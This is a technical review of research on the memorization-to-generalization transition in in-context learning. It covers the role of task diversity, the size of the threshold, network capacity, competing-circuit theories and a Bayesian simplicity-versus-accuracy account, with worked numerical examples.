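Other properties of the data matter besides M. In one of the earliest experiments on this question, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave a transformer eight labelled images of handwritten characters from many alphabets, then a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the label or find it among the eight examples. To see which it did, they tested it on new characters with randomly assigned labels, and separately on familiar characters that did not appear among the examples.

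Here, M corresponds to the number of character classes, since each class adds a label to memorize. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 made the network better at using the examples and worse at answering from memory. Rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 classes strengthened both effects. Each class also appears less often when there are more classes, but this does not fully explain the result, because the network memorized more slowly with 1,600 classes even after the same number of appearances per class.

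The extra classes helped only if the data were also "bursty", meaning that an item tends to recur within a short stretch, as a rare name does in a news article. In the bursty sequences, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight examples, while in the other sequences the examples were random and rarely included it. Networks trained on burstier data relied more on the examples.

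Chan and colleagues then made some classes much more common than others. They set each class's frequency in proportion to 1/rank^s, where rank 1 is the most common class and a larger s means a more uneven distribution. At s = 1, which roughly matches word frequencies in natural languages, the network memorized the ten most common classes but never the rare ones, and it still used the examples for new classes. So a network trained on both common and rare items can hold both kinds of solution, and a single threshold for the whole network may not describe it correctly.

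Chan and colleagues tried too few class counts to locate a threshold. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a threshold in a simplified version of the task, with random lists of numbers instead of images and only two labels. Each sequence contained 100 labelled items, one of which matched the query. A transformer with a single attention layer memorized the labels when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items in total, and looked them up in the sequence when there were far more.

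### Networks other than transformers

Chan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on their character sequences. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers. Their LSTMs never did better than chance on new characters, although they matched the transformer in depth and number of weights. On new MNIST tasks, Kirsch and colleagues' LSTM reached 25.4% accuracy after 99 examples, while their transformer reached 73.7%. That LSTM had trained on 2^25 tasks (about 34 million), so a lack of task diversity does not explain its lower accuracy.

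Kirsch and colleagues attribute the gap to memory. A network must store what it learns from the examples until the query arrives. Their LSTM had a hidden state of 256 numbers, while a transformer keeps separate information for every position and layer, well over 10,000 numbers in their standard setup. When they varied the memory size in several designs, accuracy tracked memory size much more closely than the number of weights. Memory does not fully explain the LSTM's result, because larger LSTMs were also harder to train. Another design, built from many small LSTMs that share their weights, scored 79%, so reading items one at a time does not by itself prevent task learning.

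The switch also appears in networks without attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, repeated the eight-dimensional regression experiment with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers. These MLPs received all the examples at once as one long input. With few training tasks, their error was close to that of dMMSE, the memorizing predictor. As M rose, their error quickly shifted to that of ridge, the general predictor. Transformers switched at a somewhat smaller M. The same switch appeared when the task was to label points by cluster. Kirsch and colleagues' one-image classifier was also an MLP, so it failed on new tasks because it received only one image, not because of its network type. Plain MLPs do have trouble with long inputs, and in regression they failed to learn from context at all with more than 26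 examples.

State space models are a more recent alternative to transformers. Like an LSTM, they read items in order and store them in a memory of fixed size, and many have a gate that makes older contents fade. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fading can lead a network to memorize even when its memory is large enough for the general solution. The paper's simplified model has P items with fixed labels, but each label shown in the context has a small probability ε of being flipped. The correct answer is the label shown, even if it was flipped. Memorizing the usual labels therefore gives the right answer most of the time, while looking the item up in the context always does.

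At the start of training, the ratio between the growth of looking up and the growth of memorizing is

Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

where α is the fraction of an example's signal that remains when the query arrives. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, looking up grows faster once there are about 97 items. If only a hundredth of the signal remains, it takes about 8,200. Stronger fading thus raises the number of items needed to favor the general solution early on. In this model, looking up eventually wins in either case, but strong fading can delay it enormously.

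Trained networks behaved in much the same way. In one experiment, memorizing alone would have got 43% of the answers right. State space models that started training with weak gates reached perfect accuracy, while those that started with strong gates were still at about 43% when training ended. But stronger gates also helped the networks handle sequences longer than those in training, so removing the fading altogether is not an obvious remedy.

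Memory size still seems to matter, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ease of training. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026), a state space model called Mamba-2 needed four times the width each time the problem size doubled, while successful transformers needed a width of only 10 to 24. On the largest problem, no Mamba-2 model succeeded, and doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.19. A lack of memory cannot explain that drop, because a wider network can compute the same thing as a narrower one by leaving the extra width unused.

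### Counts that don't compare, and runs that disagree

In every setting where a network learned from its context at all, increasing the diversity of training tasks moved it from memorizing those tasks toward a general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this when networks predicted draws from urns, and Gibson and colleagues saw it when networks predicted Markov chains.

These numbers are not directly comparable, however. The 256 modular tasks are 30% of all possible ones, whereas there are infinitely many possible regression vectors. A "task" also ranges from one item with one of two labels to a whole scrambling of the digits. The researchers also measured different things. He et al. counted a network as successful if it was at least 75% accurate, while Raventós et al. looked for the M at which extra data starts to favor the general solution.

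The amount of information in a task also doesn't explain the order of the thresholds. Modular arithmetic has the lowest threshold, although each task is just two numbers from 0 to 28, which take less than 10 bits to store, far less than a scrambling matrix. If storage space alone set the threshold, tasks that take less space should stay memorized up to larger values of M.

The settings also differ in how sudden the change is. Kirsch and colleagues trained small transformers on MNIST tasks, with 32 random seeds for each number of tasks around the transition. Almost every run fell into one of two clusters, memorizing or generalizing. Some runs began to generalize at about 6,000 tasks, and with more tasks all of them did. The transition was much smoother with tasks made from Fashion-MNIST.

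On MNIST, the runs that generalized had the lower training loss, the reverse of what happened in regression. A small transformer probably could not memorize 6,000 scramblings well, so the general method worked better even on the training tasks.

Nguyen and Reddy found the same split in about 250 runs with 9,666 items, close to their threshold. Most runs either learned to look up labels fairly early or never did. In their theory, the time a network takes to learn this depends exponentially on how strongly it attends to matching items before training. Small differences in the starting weights can therefore change the timing greatly, and some networks memorize the labels first.

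Such a split affects how sharp a threshold looks on a graph. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that successful runs score 100% and failed runs 50%, and that the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as M grows. The average score climbs steadily from 55% to 75% to 95%, but the most common score jumps from 50% to 100%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) documents this pattern in networks learning to add long numbers, where larger networks succeeded more often. A researcher who trains one network at each size will probably see a jump, even though the average over many runs rises smoothly. A smooth average could come from networks that change gradually or from a changing mixture of successes and failures, so researchers need the scores of individual runs to tell which.

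## What determines how many tasks are needed?

Researchers can calculate the required number of tasks exactly for one simplified network. It is about equal to the number of dimensions in the regression problem, so this network needs about eight tasks for the eight-dimensional problem on which a full transformer needed thousands. Comparing the two networks helps to show what sets the threshold, because the simplified one can't memorize the way a full transformer can.

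### A network with an exact theory

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied regression with a single layer of linear attention. This is attention without the step that turns match scores into weights adding up to 1. Apart from one small extra term, the network's prediction for a new input x is

prediction = x · Av, with v = (d/ℓ) Σ xᵢyᵢ

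Here d is the dimension of the task, ℓ is the number of examples in the sequence, and A is a d-by-d matrix of weights. The vector v is a rough estimate of the regression vector w. If an input coordinate tends to be positive when the output is positive, the matching entry of v is positive, and with enough examples v approaches w. The factor d is needed because the inputs have variance 1/d. Training only has to choose A. If A leaves v unchanged, the network solves every task given enough examples, so it can represent a general solution.

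The prediction is linear in A, so finding the best A is itself a ridge regression on the training sequences. Lu and colleagues calculated the resulting error with random matrix theory. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agreed with the formulas.

The theory applies when d is large and three ratios stay fixed:

α = ℓ/d, κ = M/d, τ = n/d²

where n is the number of training sequences. A task has d unknown numbers, so the network needs on the order of d examples to estimate it. It also takes on the order of d tasks to reveal how tasks vary across d dimensions. A has about d² entries, so the number of training sequences must grow like d² to determine them.

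To detect memorization, Lu and colleagues subtracted the network's error on its training tasks from its error on new ones. The ridge estimator makes the same error on both, so its gap is zero. For the network, when sequences are long and training data plentiful, the gap is

(1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and 0 if κ > 1

where ρ is the noise variance and c is the ratio τ/α. Without noise, this is just 1 − κ. A network trained on half as many tasks as there are dimensions has a gap of 0.5, which is half the variance of the outputs. The gap shrinks in a straight line as tasks are added, reaches zero at κ = 1 and stays there. With shorter sequences the corner is rounded, and the gap at large κ shrinks in proportion to 1/κ.

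A small example shows why the change comes when M equals d. Suppose each task consists of three numbers and the training tasks are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third number is always zero in training, so a matrix A that passes it on doesn't reduce the training error, and a very slight penalty on large weights sets that part of A to zero. Given a new task (1, 1, 1), the network estimates (1, 1, 0), however many examples it sees. The estimate misses a third of the task's squared length, which is 1 − κ for two tasks in three dimensions. With a third training task whose third number isn't zero, the network would learn to estimate all three numbers. In general, it takes at least d vectors to span a d-dimensional space, and d randomly drawn vectors almost always do.

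### Why full transformers need so many more

The network in this example also solves the task (3, −2, 0), which it never saw in training. The dMMSE estimator would instead converge to (1, 0, 0), the nearer of its two stored tasks. "Memorizing" means something weaker here than in the experiments with full transformers, because linear attention stores the directions of its training tasks and solves any combination of them.

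The network could not carry out dMMSE even with perfect training. If every output in a sequence doubles, the network's prediction doubles too, but the dMMSE estimate can't keep growing this way because it is always an average of stored tasks. The network also has little room to store tasks. With d = 8, it has 72 weights that affect its predictions, as many as the numbers in nine regression vectors.

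A full transformer can come close to dMMSE, so there is a much stronger alternative to its general solution. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times the dimension d for their main network. The required number of tasks seems to grow in proportion to d in both settings, but the multiplier is very different.

The ability to carry out dMMSE is probably not the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues trained a small transformer with two ordinary attention layers on tasks with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. Its gap was nearly the same function of M/d in all three cases, which supports M/d as the right scale. The gap approached zero even before M reached d, so ordinary attention alone does not raise the threshold into the thousands.

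But that transformer had much less opportunity to memorize. It represented each position with only d + 1 numbers and trained on 10d² sequences, or 4,000 for 20 dimensions and 64,000 for 80, going over them thousands of times. The main network of Raventós and colleagues was deeper and saw 128 million different sequences. Lu and colleagues also looked for the point where the performance gap between new and old tasks closes, not where the effect of extra data reverses. Too much differs between the experiments to say how much each factor contributes.

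### Which new tasks, and which network?

The theory of Lu and colleagues assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that tasks vary equally in all directions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. Its theory allows training tasks to vary much more in some directions than in others, and new tasks to have a different pattern of variation.

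The error then has two parts, one of which depends on how well the two patterns match. Letey and colleagues offer a simplified measure of mismatch as an analogy. It divides the variance of the new tasks by that of the training tasks in each direction and averages the results. If the training tasks have variance 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the new tasks vary only in the first direction, with variance 2, the mismatch is (2/1.5 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.67. If the new tasks instead vary only in the second direction, with the same variance, it is (0 + 2/0.5)/2 = 2. The exact measure also accounts for the noise in the network's examples and for its training on only M samples of the training distribution.

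Letey and colleagues tested the formula in 120 dimensions, using training tasks whose variance declined evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest. The error fell steadily as the number of training tasks, M, grew if the new tasks matched the training tasks well. If the match was poor, adding training tasks did not reliably reduce the error, and in some cases the error kept rising. The same measure predicted how well nonlinear transformers did on regression. A threshold in M therefore has a clear meaning only for a given set of new tasks.

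The number of tasks needed also depends on how the network represents its inputs. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two networks on tasks where the output is a fixed curved function of a weighted sum of the inputs, and only the weights differ between tasks. Both networks have one layer of linear attention. The "kernel learner" expands the 32 input numbers into 559 fixed features, including products of pairs of inputs, before applying attention. The "feature learner" applies attention to the 32 raw inputs, then passes the result through a learned curve. The attention matrix has about 312,000 parameters in the kernel learner and 1,024 in the feature learner.

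Gu and colleagues trained both networks on 24 tasks and 1.2 million sequences. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |

The kernel learner was slightly better on the tasks it had seen and much worse on new ones. In the theory, the outcome depends on the ratio of the number of tasks to the number of dimensions in which the network's attention works. With 24 tasks, this ratio is 0.75 for the feature learner and 0.04 for the kernel learner, so the same training set can be nearly diverse enough for one network and far too narrow for another. As the number of tasks grew, the kernel learner lost its advantage on the training tasks. It also needed far more data, and with about 37,000 sequences it was worse on both seen and new tasks. These predictions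 come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they closely matched the trained networks.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) calculates how linear attention changes throughout training. The prediction is linear in the weights, so the equations for gradient training have an exact solution. Certain combinations of weights evolve independently, and each approaches its final value exponentially at its own rate. With ten-dimensional tasks and 100 examples per sequence, the training loss fell quickly for both 10 and 100 training tasks. Error on new tasks fell steadily with 100 training tasks but rose with 10, so the network trained on 10 tasks did worse than the untrained network, which always predicted zero. Tasks with more dimensions required a larger training set.

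Each task in this model appears in exactly one sequence, though, so the number of tasks is also the number of sequences. A network with 110 relevant weights and 10 sequences can overfit in the usual sense, by fitting just those sequences. In a simplified version without weight decay, fewer than d² sequences leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and the network switched to generalizing only above d² sequences. Lu and colleagues also found that the number of sequences has to grow like d², but in their theory the number of tasks only has to grow like d. So although the model explains how training can help or harm performance on new tasks, it doesn't isolate the effect of task diversity. Bai and Huang note that their switch is not a phase transition in the strict sense, since they did not take the limit of very large networks and datasets.

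### Number or spread?

M counts tasks however similar they are. A million cities with almost the same fare would give M = 1,000,000 but provide little information about a city where fares are ten times higher. To test how much this matters, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* varied the task spread (how much the tasks differ) separately from the number of tasks.

Each task was a ten-dimensional regression vector of length 1, so it can be treated as a point on a sphere. The training tasks came only from a cap around one fixed point, the pole. The cap's size is measured by its half-angle, the largest angle between the pole and any task in the cap. A half-angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it. In the main experiment, every training sequence used a newly drawn task from the cap, so there was no short list of tasks to memorize.

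The researchers trained 12 ten-layer transformers, one for each cap size from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each sequence had 50 noiseless examples. They then tested every transformer on tasks from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole, up to the opposite side.

Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° solved new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps had low and almost equal error in every band, including the bands with no training tasks. They performed much like ordinary least squares, which ignores where tasks usually lie, but their error did not drop to exactly zero after ten examples as least squares error does. With only a few examples, networks trained on small caps beat least squares inside the cap because their predictions could use the cap's location.

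As with ridge and dMMSE, networks that solve tasks outside the training region depart from the optimal predictor for tasks inside it. The Bayesian predictor for a cap gives zero probability to every task outside the cap, so for a task on the far side it can do little better than use the closest task in the cap. Transformers did better than this on the far side once the training cap reached 45°, well below the 120° transition.

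A 120° cap leaves out little of the sphere. In ten dimensions, most of the surface lies close to the equator, so the cap covers about 94% of it. With added noise of variance 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°, where the cap leaves out less than 1%. The missing tasks are still quite unlike the training tasks, up to 60° from the nearest one in the first case and 45° in the second. But the network has not generalized from a small part of the space, because its training tasks had to come from a region covering about 94% of it or more.

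However, the share of the surface does not seem to determine the transition. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere, yet the transition stayed near 120°. It also stayed there for networks with two, three and ten layers. By contrast, the threshold in M rose with both dimension and network size in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. The transition angle did depend on the kind of problem. It was about 135° when the network had to sort inputs into two classes, and about 60° or 135° in a small nonlinear problem, depending on how the researchers drew the task parameters.

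They then varied both quantities together, training 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of all 12 sizes. A network counted as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error for the tasks in question. The results fall into three regions:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a small cap | Succeeds | Fails |
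| Many, from a large cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The boundaries between these regions depend on both the number of tasks and the size of the cap. A larger cap needs more tasks, probably because the same number becomes too sparse over a larger area. With few tasks, widening the cap can therefore make the network worse even at new tasks inside it. Adding tasks does not make up for a small cap. The networks in the main experiment had an endless supply of tasks and still failed on the far side when the cap was small. The tasks must be both numerous enough and spread widely enough, and M measures only their number.

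Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of how a network can solve tasks from a region it never saw. They again used linear attention, but drew the training tasks from several separate subspaces. In a three-number version, some training tasks would have only the first number different from zero, and others only the second. With unlimited data and long sequences, the trained network also solves mixtures such as (1, 1, 0), even though training never includes one. If new tasks tilt away from the span of the training tasks by an angle θ, the error is

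q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of dimensions that the training tasks span and σ² is the noise variance. At 30°, sin²θ is 0.25, so the network misses a quarter of the average task's squared length. This is the same kind of loss as in the example with (1, 1, 1), where the third number disappeared. A transformer with the GPT-2 design showed the same pattern, succeeding inside the span and failing outside it.

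Kwon and colleagues propose that span explains the apparent ability to generalize beyond the training distribution. Span explains why such generalization is possible, but not why the cap has to be so large. Even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions and so spans the whole space. If span were enough, a transformer trained on that cap should solve tasks everywhere, given enough examples. It doesn't, possibly because a full transformer can learn the shape of the cap and use it to rule out tasks outside it, just as it can learn a list of tasks. Linear attention cannot represent such a boundary.

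### Does a larger network need more tasks or fewer?

Increasing a network's size may both give it more room to memorize and allow it to carry out a more complicated general method. This could explain why two of the main experiments found seemingly opposite effects of size. In regression, the threshold tended to rise with network size. With scrambled digits, Kirsch and colleagues found that transformers solved new tasks only if they were large enough and had many training tasks. Ridge regression in eight dimensions may be simple enough for even the smaller regression network to approximate, in which case additional size mainly makes memorizing easier and raises the threshold. Learning to classify scrambled images from a few dozen examples is harder, and a small transformer may be unable to do it however many tasks it trains on.

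Both effects have some support. The kernel learner of Gu and colleagues had about 300 times as many attention weights as the feature learner, and with enough data it was better on training tasks and worse on new ones. In support of the other effect, only the deeper network in the modular arithmetic experiments got beyond ratio matching. But a larger transformer also has more memory for the examples, which may be why size helped on the digit tasks, where accuracy closely tracked memory.

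If the explanation is right, the two experiments should show similar patterns over a wider range of model sizes. Among digit transformers large enough to learn the general method, the larger ones should need more tasks before they switch to it. A sufficiently small regression transformer should fail to match ridge regression at any number of training tasks M.

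## Why does training reach the general solution before it has memorized the tasks?

The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so a network that learns the general solution instead must lack the capacity to memorize the tasks, memorize them too slowly, or be biased against memorizing them. Researchers have developed explanations of all three kinds, and the evidence is weakest for a simple lack of capacity.

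### Does the network run out of room?

If a network can store only a limited number of tasks, it has to leave some out or store them all inaccurately once the number of training tasks, M, exceeds that limit. The general method needs the same capacity however many tasks there are, so at that point it may give a lower loss even on the training tasks.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report a similar pattern in language models. They first trained models on random data, which contain nothing to generalize from, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. With larger and larger text datasets, the models memorized until they reached this capacity, then began to generalize and retained less about individual texts.

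The regression thresholds seem to fit this account at first. The main network of Raventós and colleagues had about 1.6 million weights and their small one about 200,000, by a standard count for the GPT-2 design (12 × layers × width²). The main network thus had about eight times as many weights, and its threshold was also about eight times as high.

But the main network probably had more than enough capacity to store the tasks. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 5.7 million bits, or about 22 bits for each of the 262,144 numbers in 2^15 regression vectors. Storing each number to two decimal places takes only about 10 bits. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured the capacity of these particular networks, and a network must also use some of its weights to compare the stored tasks with the examples.

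The experiments with longer regression vectors are a better test. Longer vectors take more room, so if storage were the limit, a network of fixed size should store fewer of them and switch at a smaller M. Instead, the threshold of the 12-layer network rose from about 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions (about 131,000 numbers) to about 2^16 in 32 dimensions (2.1 million numbers). Storage probably wasn't the limit at 131,000 numbers if the same network was still moving toward memorization with nearly 16 times as many. Longer vectors also make ridge regression harder to learn, which could raise the threshold, but then the threshold depends on the difficulty of the general method as well as the room for memorizing.

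Two other results from the same experiments also count against the idea that the network generalizes simply because it lacks the capacity to memorize the tasks. Widening the main network left its threshold unchanged, and the network did better on new tasks than the smoothed version of dMMSE, the most obvious model of an imprecise memory.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured capacity and learning speed separately. They trained two-layer transformers to divide modulo a prime number, using half of all possible pairs. There is only one task here, so memorizing means storing examples, but the networks can still either store a table or learn a general method. When Song and Ye replaced the answers with random ones, the networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 answers, which take about 43,000 bits to store, so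 a network with 55,000 weights should be just large enough to store them.

Yet networks much larger than needed to memorize the training set still learned to divide without memorizing it first. Only networks considerably larger than these memorized the training answers and then learned the general method after a delay, a pattern known as grokking.

Song and Ye explain the difference by speed. The number of passes through the data that a network needed to memorize random answers was roughly

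12 × exp(11.1 f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers take up. Memorizing takes about 37 passes if the answers fill a tenth of the network's capacity and about 3,100 if they fill half. A larger network therefore memorizes the same data much faster, even if a smaller one also has room for it. The time needed to learn division fell less steeply with size. The two times crossed close to the size at which networks began to memorize first, although the crossing was consistently somewhat off.

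They then extrapolated the two trends to larger primes, which give larger training sets. This implied that beyond a prime of about 168, no network size would reliably lead to memorizing first. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried memorized first in all ten runs. Capacity therefore affects the outcome long before the network is full, by changing how long memorization takes.

### A race between two circuits

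Nguyen and Reddy developed a theory of such a race for their item-labelling task, in which a network can either memorize the labels of M items or copy the matching item's label from the sequence. Each label is +1 or −1, and each sequence shows ℓ labelled items, usually 100. The network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP.

To make the mathematics manageable, Nguyen and Reddy proposed a simpler model in which the two solutions just add up:

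score for label +1 = MLP(x) + w Σ sⱼyⱼ

Here x is the item to label, yⱼ is the label of item j in the sequence, sⱼ is the share of attention that item j receives, and w is the weight given to the copied label. The MLP looks only at x, so it can memorize but not copy. The second term uses only labels in the sequence, so it can copy but not memorize. The matching item's share of attention is approximately

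e^a / (e^a + ℓ − 1)

where a measures how strongly attention favors a match. With 100 items, this share is 1% when a = 0 and over 99% when a = 10. Learning to copy therefore means increasing both a and w.

The two parts barely affect each other at the start. An untrained attention layer spreads its attention over 100 items, so it hardly changes the loss, and the MLP memorizes as if the attention layer were absent. In the other direction, memorization slows the attention layer by removing errors that it could have learned to correct. The growth rate of a is

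(c/ℓ) · w · e^a

where c is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls toward zero as the MLP memorizes. The factor e^a makes growth speed up as a increases, so accuracy on new items stays flat for a long time and then jumps. But if c reaches zero before the jump, growth stops and the network never learns to copy.

Adding the two parts is an assumption, so Nguyen and Reddy tested one of its consequences in the full transformer. Once the network has learned to copy but has memorized little, its loss on a new item with a match should be about e^(−w). On a familiar item without a match, attention settles on an unrelated item whose label is wrong half the time, so the average loss should be about w/2. If w = 4, for example, the two losses are about 0.018 and 2. The loss on familiar items should therefore be about minus half the logarithm of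 the loss on new ones. The full transformer's losses followed this curve closely.

That is good evidence for near-independence in this network, but it may not hold in others. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, 2025) reports that competing strategies shared parts of their circuits. In that setup, the general strategy could not emerge quickly without the slow, simultaneous development of the strategy that would later replace it. A model with two separate terms cannot represent this dependence.

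### How memorization speed sets the threshold

In this theory, the outcome depends on how much learning the attention layer can do before the MLP has removed all the errors. One can measure this with a clock that slows down as the MLP memorizes:

I(t) = 2 ∫ c dt, from the start of training to time t

While the MLP has memorized nothing, c is one half and the clock runs at normal speed. If the MLP memorizes every label, c falls to zero and the clock stops. The attention layer learns to copy when the clock reaches about

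ℓ √(2π) e^(−a₀)

where a₀ is the value of a before training. This number does not depend on M.

The reading at which the clock stops does depend on M, because more labels take longer to memorize. No existing theory gave the relationship, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training MLPs without attention on between 500 and 50,000 items. The final reading followed a power law, which they call a memorization scaling law:

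I(∞) ∝ M^ν, with ν ≈ 0.7

The network learns to copy if the final reading is higher than the one it needs. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

M* ∝ (ℓ e^(−a₀))^(1/ν)

With 100 items per sequence and a₀ = 0, copying requires a clock reading of about 251. The measured threshold was about 10,000 items, so suppose the clock stops at exactly 251 when M = 10,000. By the scaling law, it would stop at about 50 for M = 1,000, a fifth of what the attention layer needs, and at about 1,260 for M = 100,000, five times what it needs. With 200 items per sequence, the required reading rises to about 501, and M must be about 27,000 for the clock to run that long.

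The theory thus predicts that the threshold grows as ℓ^1.43. Nguyen and Reddy trained full transformers on sequences of various lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41. The match is impressive because the 0.7 behind the prediction came from networks that had no attention layer and could not copy. The theory predicts only how the threshold scales, so the value of 10,000 comes from the experiment.

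If the MLP could not store all the labels, c would never reach zero, the clock would never stop, and the attention layer would always learn to copy eventually. The theory therefore includes limited capacity as a special case. Capacity was not the limit in this network, because the MLP could memorize the labels almost perfectly at the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy leave open whether capacity sets the threshold in other networks.

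### Late learners and split outcomes

The required reading varies from run to run because a₀ depends on the random starting weights. It is about 152 if a₀ = 0.5 and about 413 if a₀ = −0.5. A symmetric spread in starting values therefore leads most runs to learn fairly early and a few to learn very late.

Nguyen and Reddy gave the network new items at every step so that they could measure these times without interference from memorization. They used about 100 random seeds for each sequence length. The learning times had the predicted long tail, and the median time grew in proportion to sequence length. Both patterns also appeared in a transformer with two attention layers.

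Near the threshold, the same small differences decide whether a run learns to copy at all. A run with a₀ = 0.1 needs the clock to reach 227, and one with a₀ = −0.1 needs it to reach 277, so if the clock stops at 251, only the first learns to copy. The clock covers most of its range early and then advances very slowly, so a run that has not learned to copy by then is unlikely to do so later. This explains why the roughly 250 runs with 9,666 items, which trained for up to 450,000 steps, form two clusters.

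The theory also predicted that networks could fail if every sequence contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. In an ordinary sequence, chance usually makes one label slightly more common than the other. The item to label is a copy of a random item from the sequence, so the more common label is slightly more likely to be correct. This weak clue pushes w upward, as copying requires. Balancing the labels removes the clue. Depending on the starting weights, w and a can then both become negative, and the network ends up with a poor solution. When Nguyen and Reddy balanced the labels, many more runs failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose sharply.

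### Simplicity against accuracy

The race depends on details of one small network. Wurgaft and colleagues instead treated training as a Bayesian choice between two strategies, the memorizing predictor and the general predictor, and ignored how the network works inside. A simpler strategy starts with a higher probability, and training raises the probability of the strategy that fits the data better.

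After t steps of training, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the memorizing strategy is

η = γ t^(1−α) (L_gen − L_mem) − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

L_gen and L_mem are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks. The memorizing predictor has the lower loss, so the first term favors memorization, and does so more strongly as training continues. K_gen and K_mem are the complexities of the two predictors in bits. The memorizing predictor is usually more complex because it has to include every training task, so the second term favors the general solution.

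The other three symbols are constants that depend on the network and the kind of task. The exponent α reflects the diminishing returns of training. If α = 0.5, for example, four times as many steps count for only twice as much evidence. A smaller β reduces the penalty for complexity, and γ sets the overall weight of the evidence.

The ideal measure of complexity would be the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor, but there is no general way to find that program. Wurgaft and colleagues instead wrote code for each predictor, added any data it needed, such as the table of training tasks, and compressed the result with four standard programs. They used the smallest file size as their measure of complexity.

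The network's predictions should then be a mixture of the two predictors' answers, with a share of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) for the memorizing predictor. With made-up values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, a difference in loss of 0.1 and a complexity penalty of 20, the evidence term is 10 after 10,000 steps, so η = −10 and the memorizing share is about 0.005%. After 40,000 steps, the evidence term equals the penalty and the share is half. After 90,000 steps, η = 10 and the share is about 99.995%. In this account, the general solution comes first because it is simpler, and the memorizing one replaces it only once there is enough evidence to outweigh the complexity penalty.

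### How well the formula predicts trained networks

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings. In the first, "balls and urns", each task is an urn with its own proportions of, say, eight kinds of ball. The network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The memorizing predictor works out which training urn the balls probably came from, while the general predictor counts the balls of each kind and adds one to every count. The second setting was linear regression, and the third was a version of the item-labelling task in which random noise slightly alters each item every time it appears.

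For each choice of settings, such as sequence length and MLP width, they trained 11 transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They then fitted one set of constants, α, β and γ, to all 11 networks throughout training, using the outputs from 80% of the combinations of M and training time and keeping the rest to check the fit.

They checked how well the formula predicted the networks' outputs, using a different measure in each setting. They also computed the correlation between the formula's predicted memorizing share and the network's measured position between the two predictors.

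| Setting | Match with the network's outputs | Correlation with its position |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Regression | 0.97 (R², the share of variation explained) | 0.99 |
| Item labelling | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The averages cover 72 sets of networks. Leaving out any one of the three constants made the predictions clearly worse. Without α, for instance, the formula predicted that networks would memorize much earlier than they did.

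The formula also predicts how long memorization takes. Setting η to zero gives the time at which the two strategies have equal shares:

t* = [ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ (L_gen − L_mem))]^(1/(1−α))

Increasing M lengthens this time in two ways. The table of tasks gets longer, which increases the complexity penalty, and the two predictors' losses move closer together. The exponent magnifies both effects. In the made-up example, suppose a larger M doubles the penalty to 40 and halves the difference in loss to 0.05. The time to equal shares then rises sixteenfold, from 40,000 steps to 640,000.

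In the urn setting, the measured time to memorize did grow faster than M. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, but extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The networks trained on 256 and 512 urns moved toward memorization more slowly than the formula predicted. An experimenter who trains for a fixed number of steps will therefore see a threshold even if every network would eventually memorize, because beyond some M memorizing takes longer than the run.

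Larger networks memorized more, as in several earlier experiments. The formula captures this through β, which fell exponentially as the MLP became wider, so a long table of tasks carries a smaller penalty in a wider network. The formula describes the effect of size without a fixed limit on storage, but it does not explain that effect, because β was fitted to the networks' behavior.

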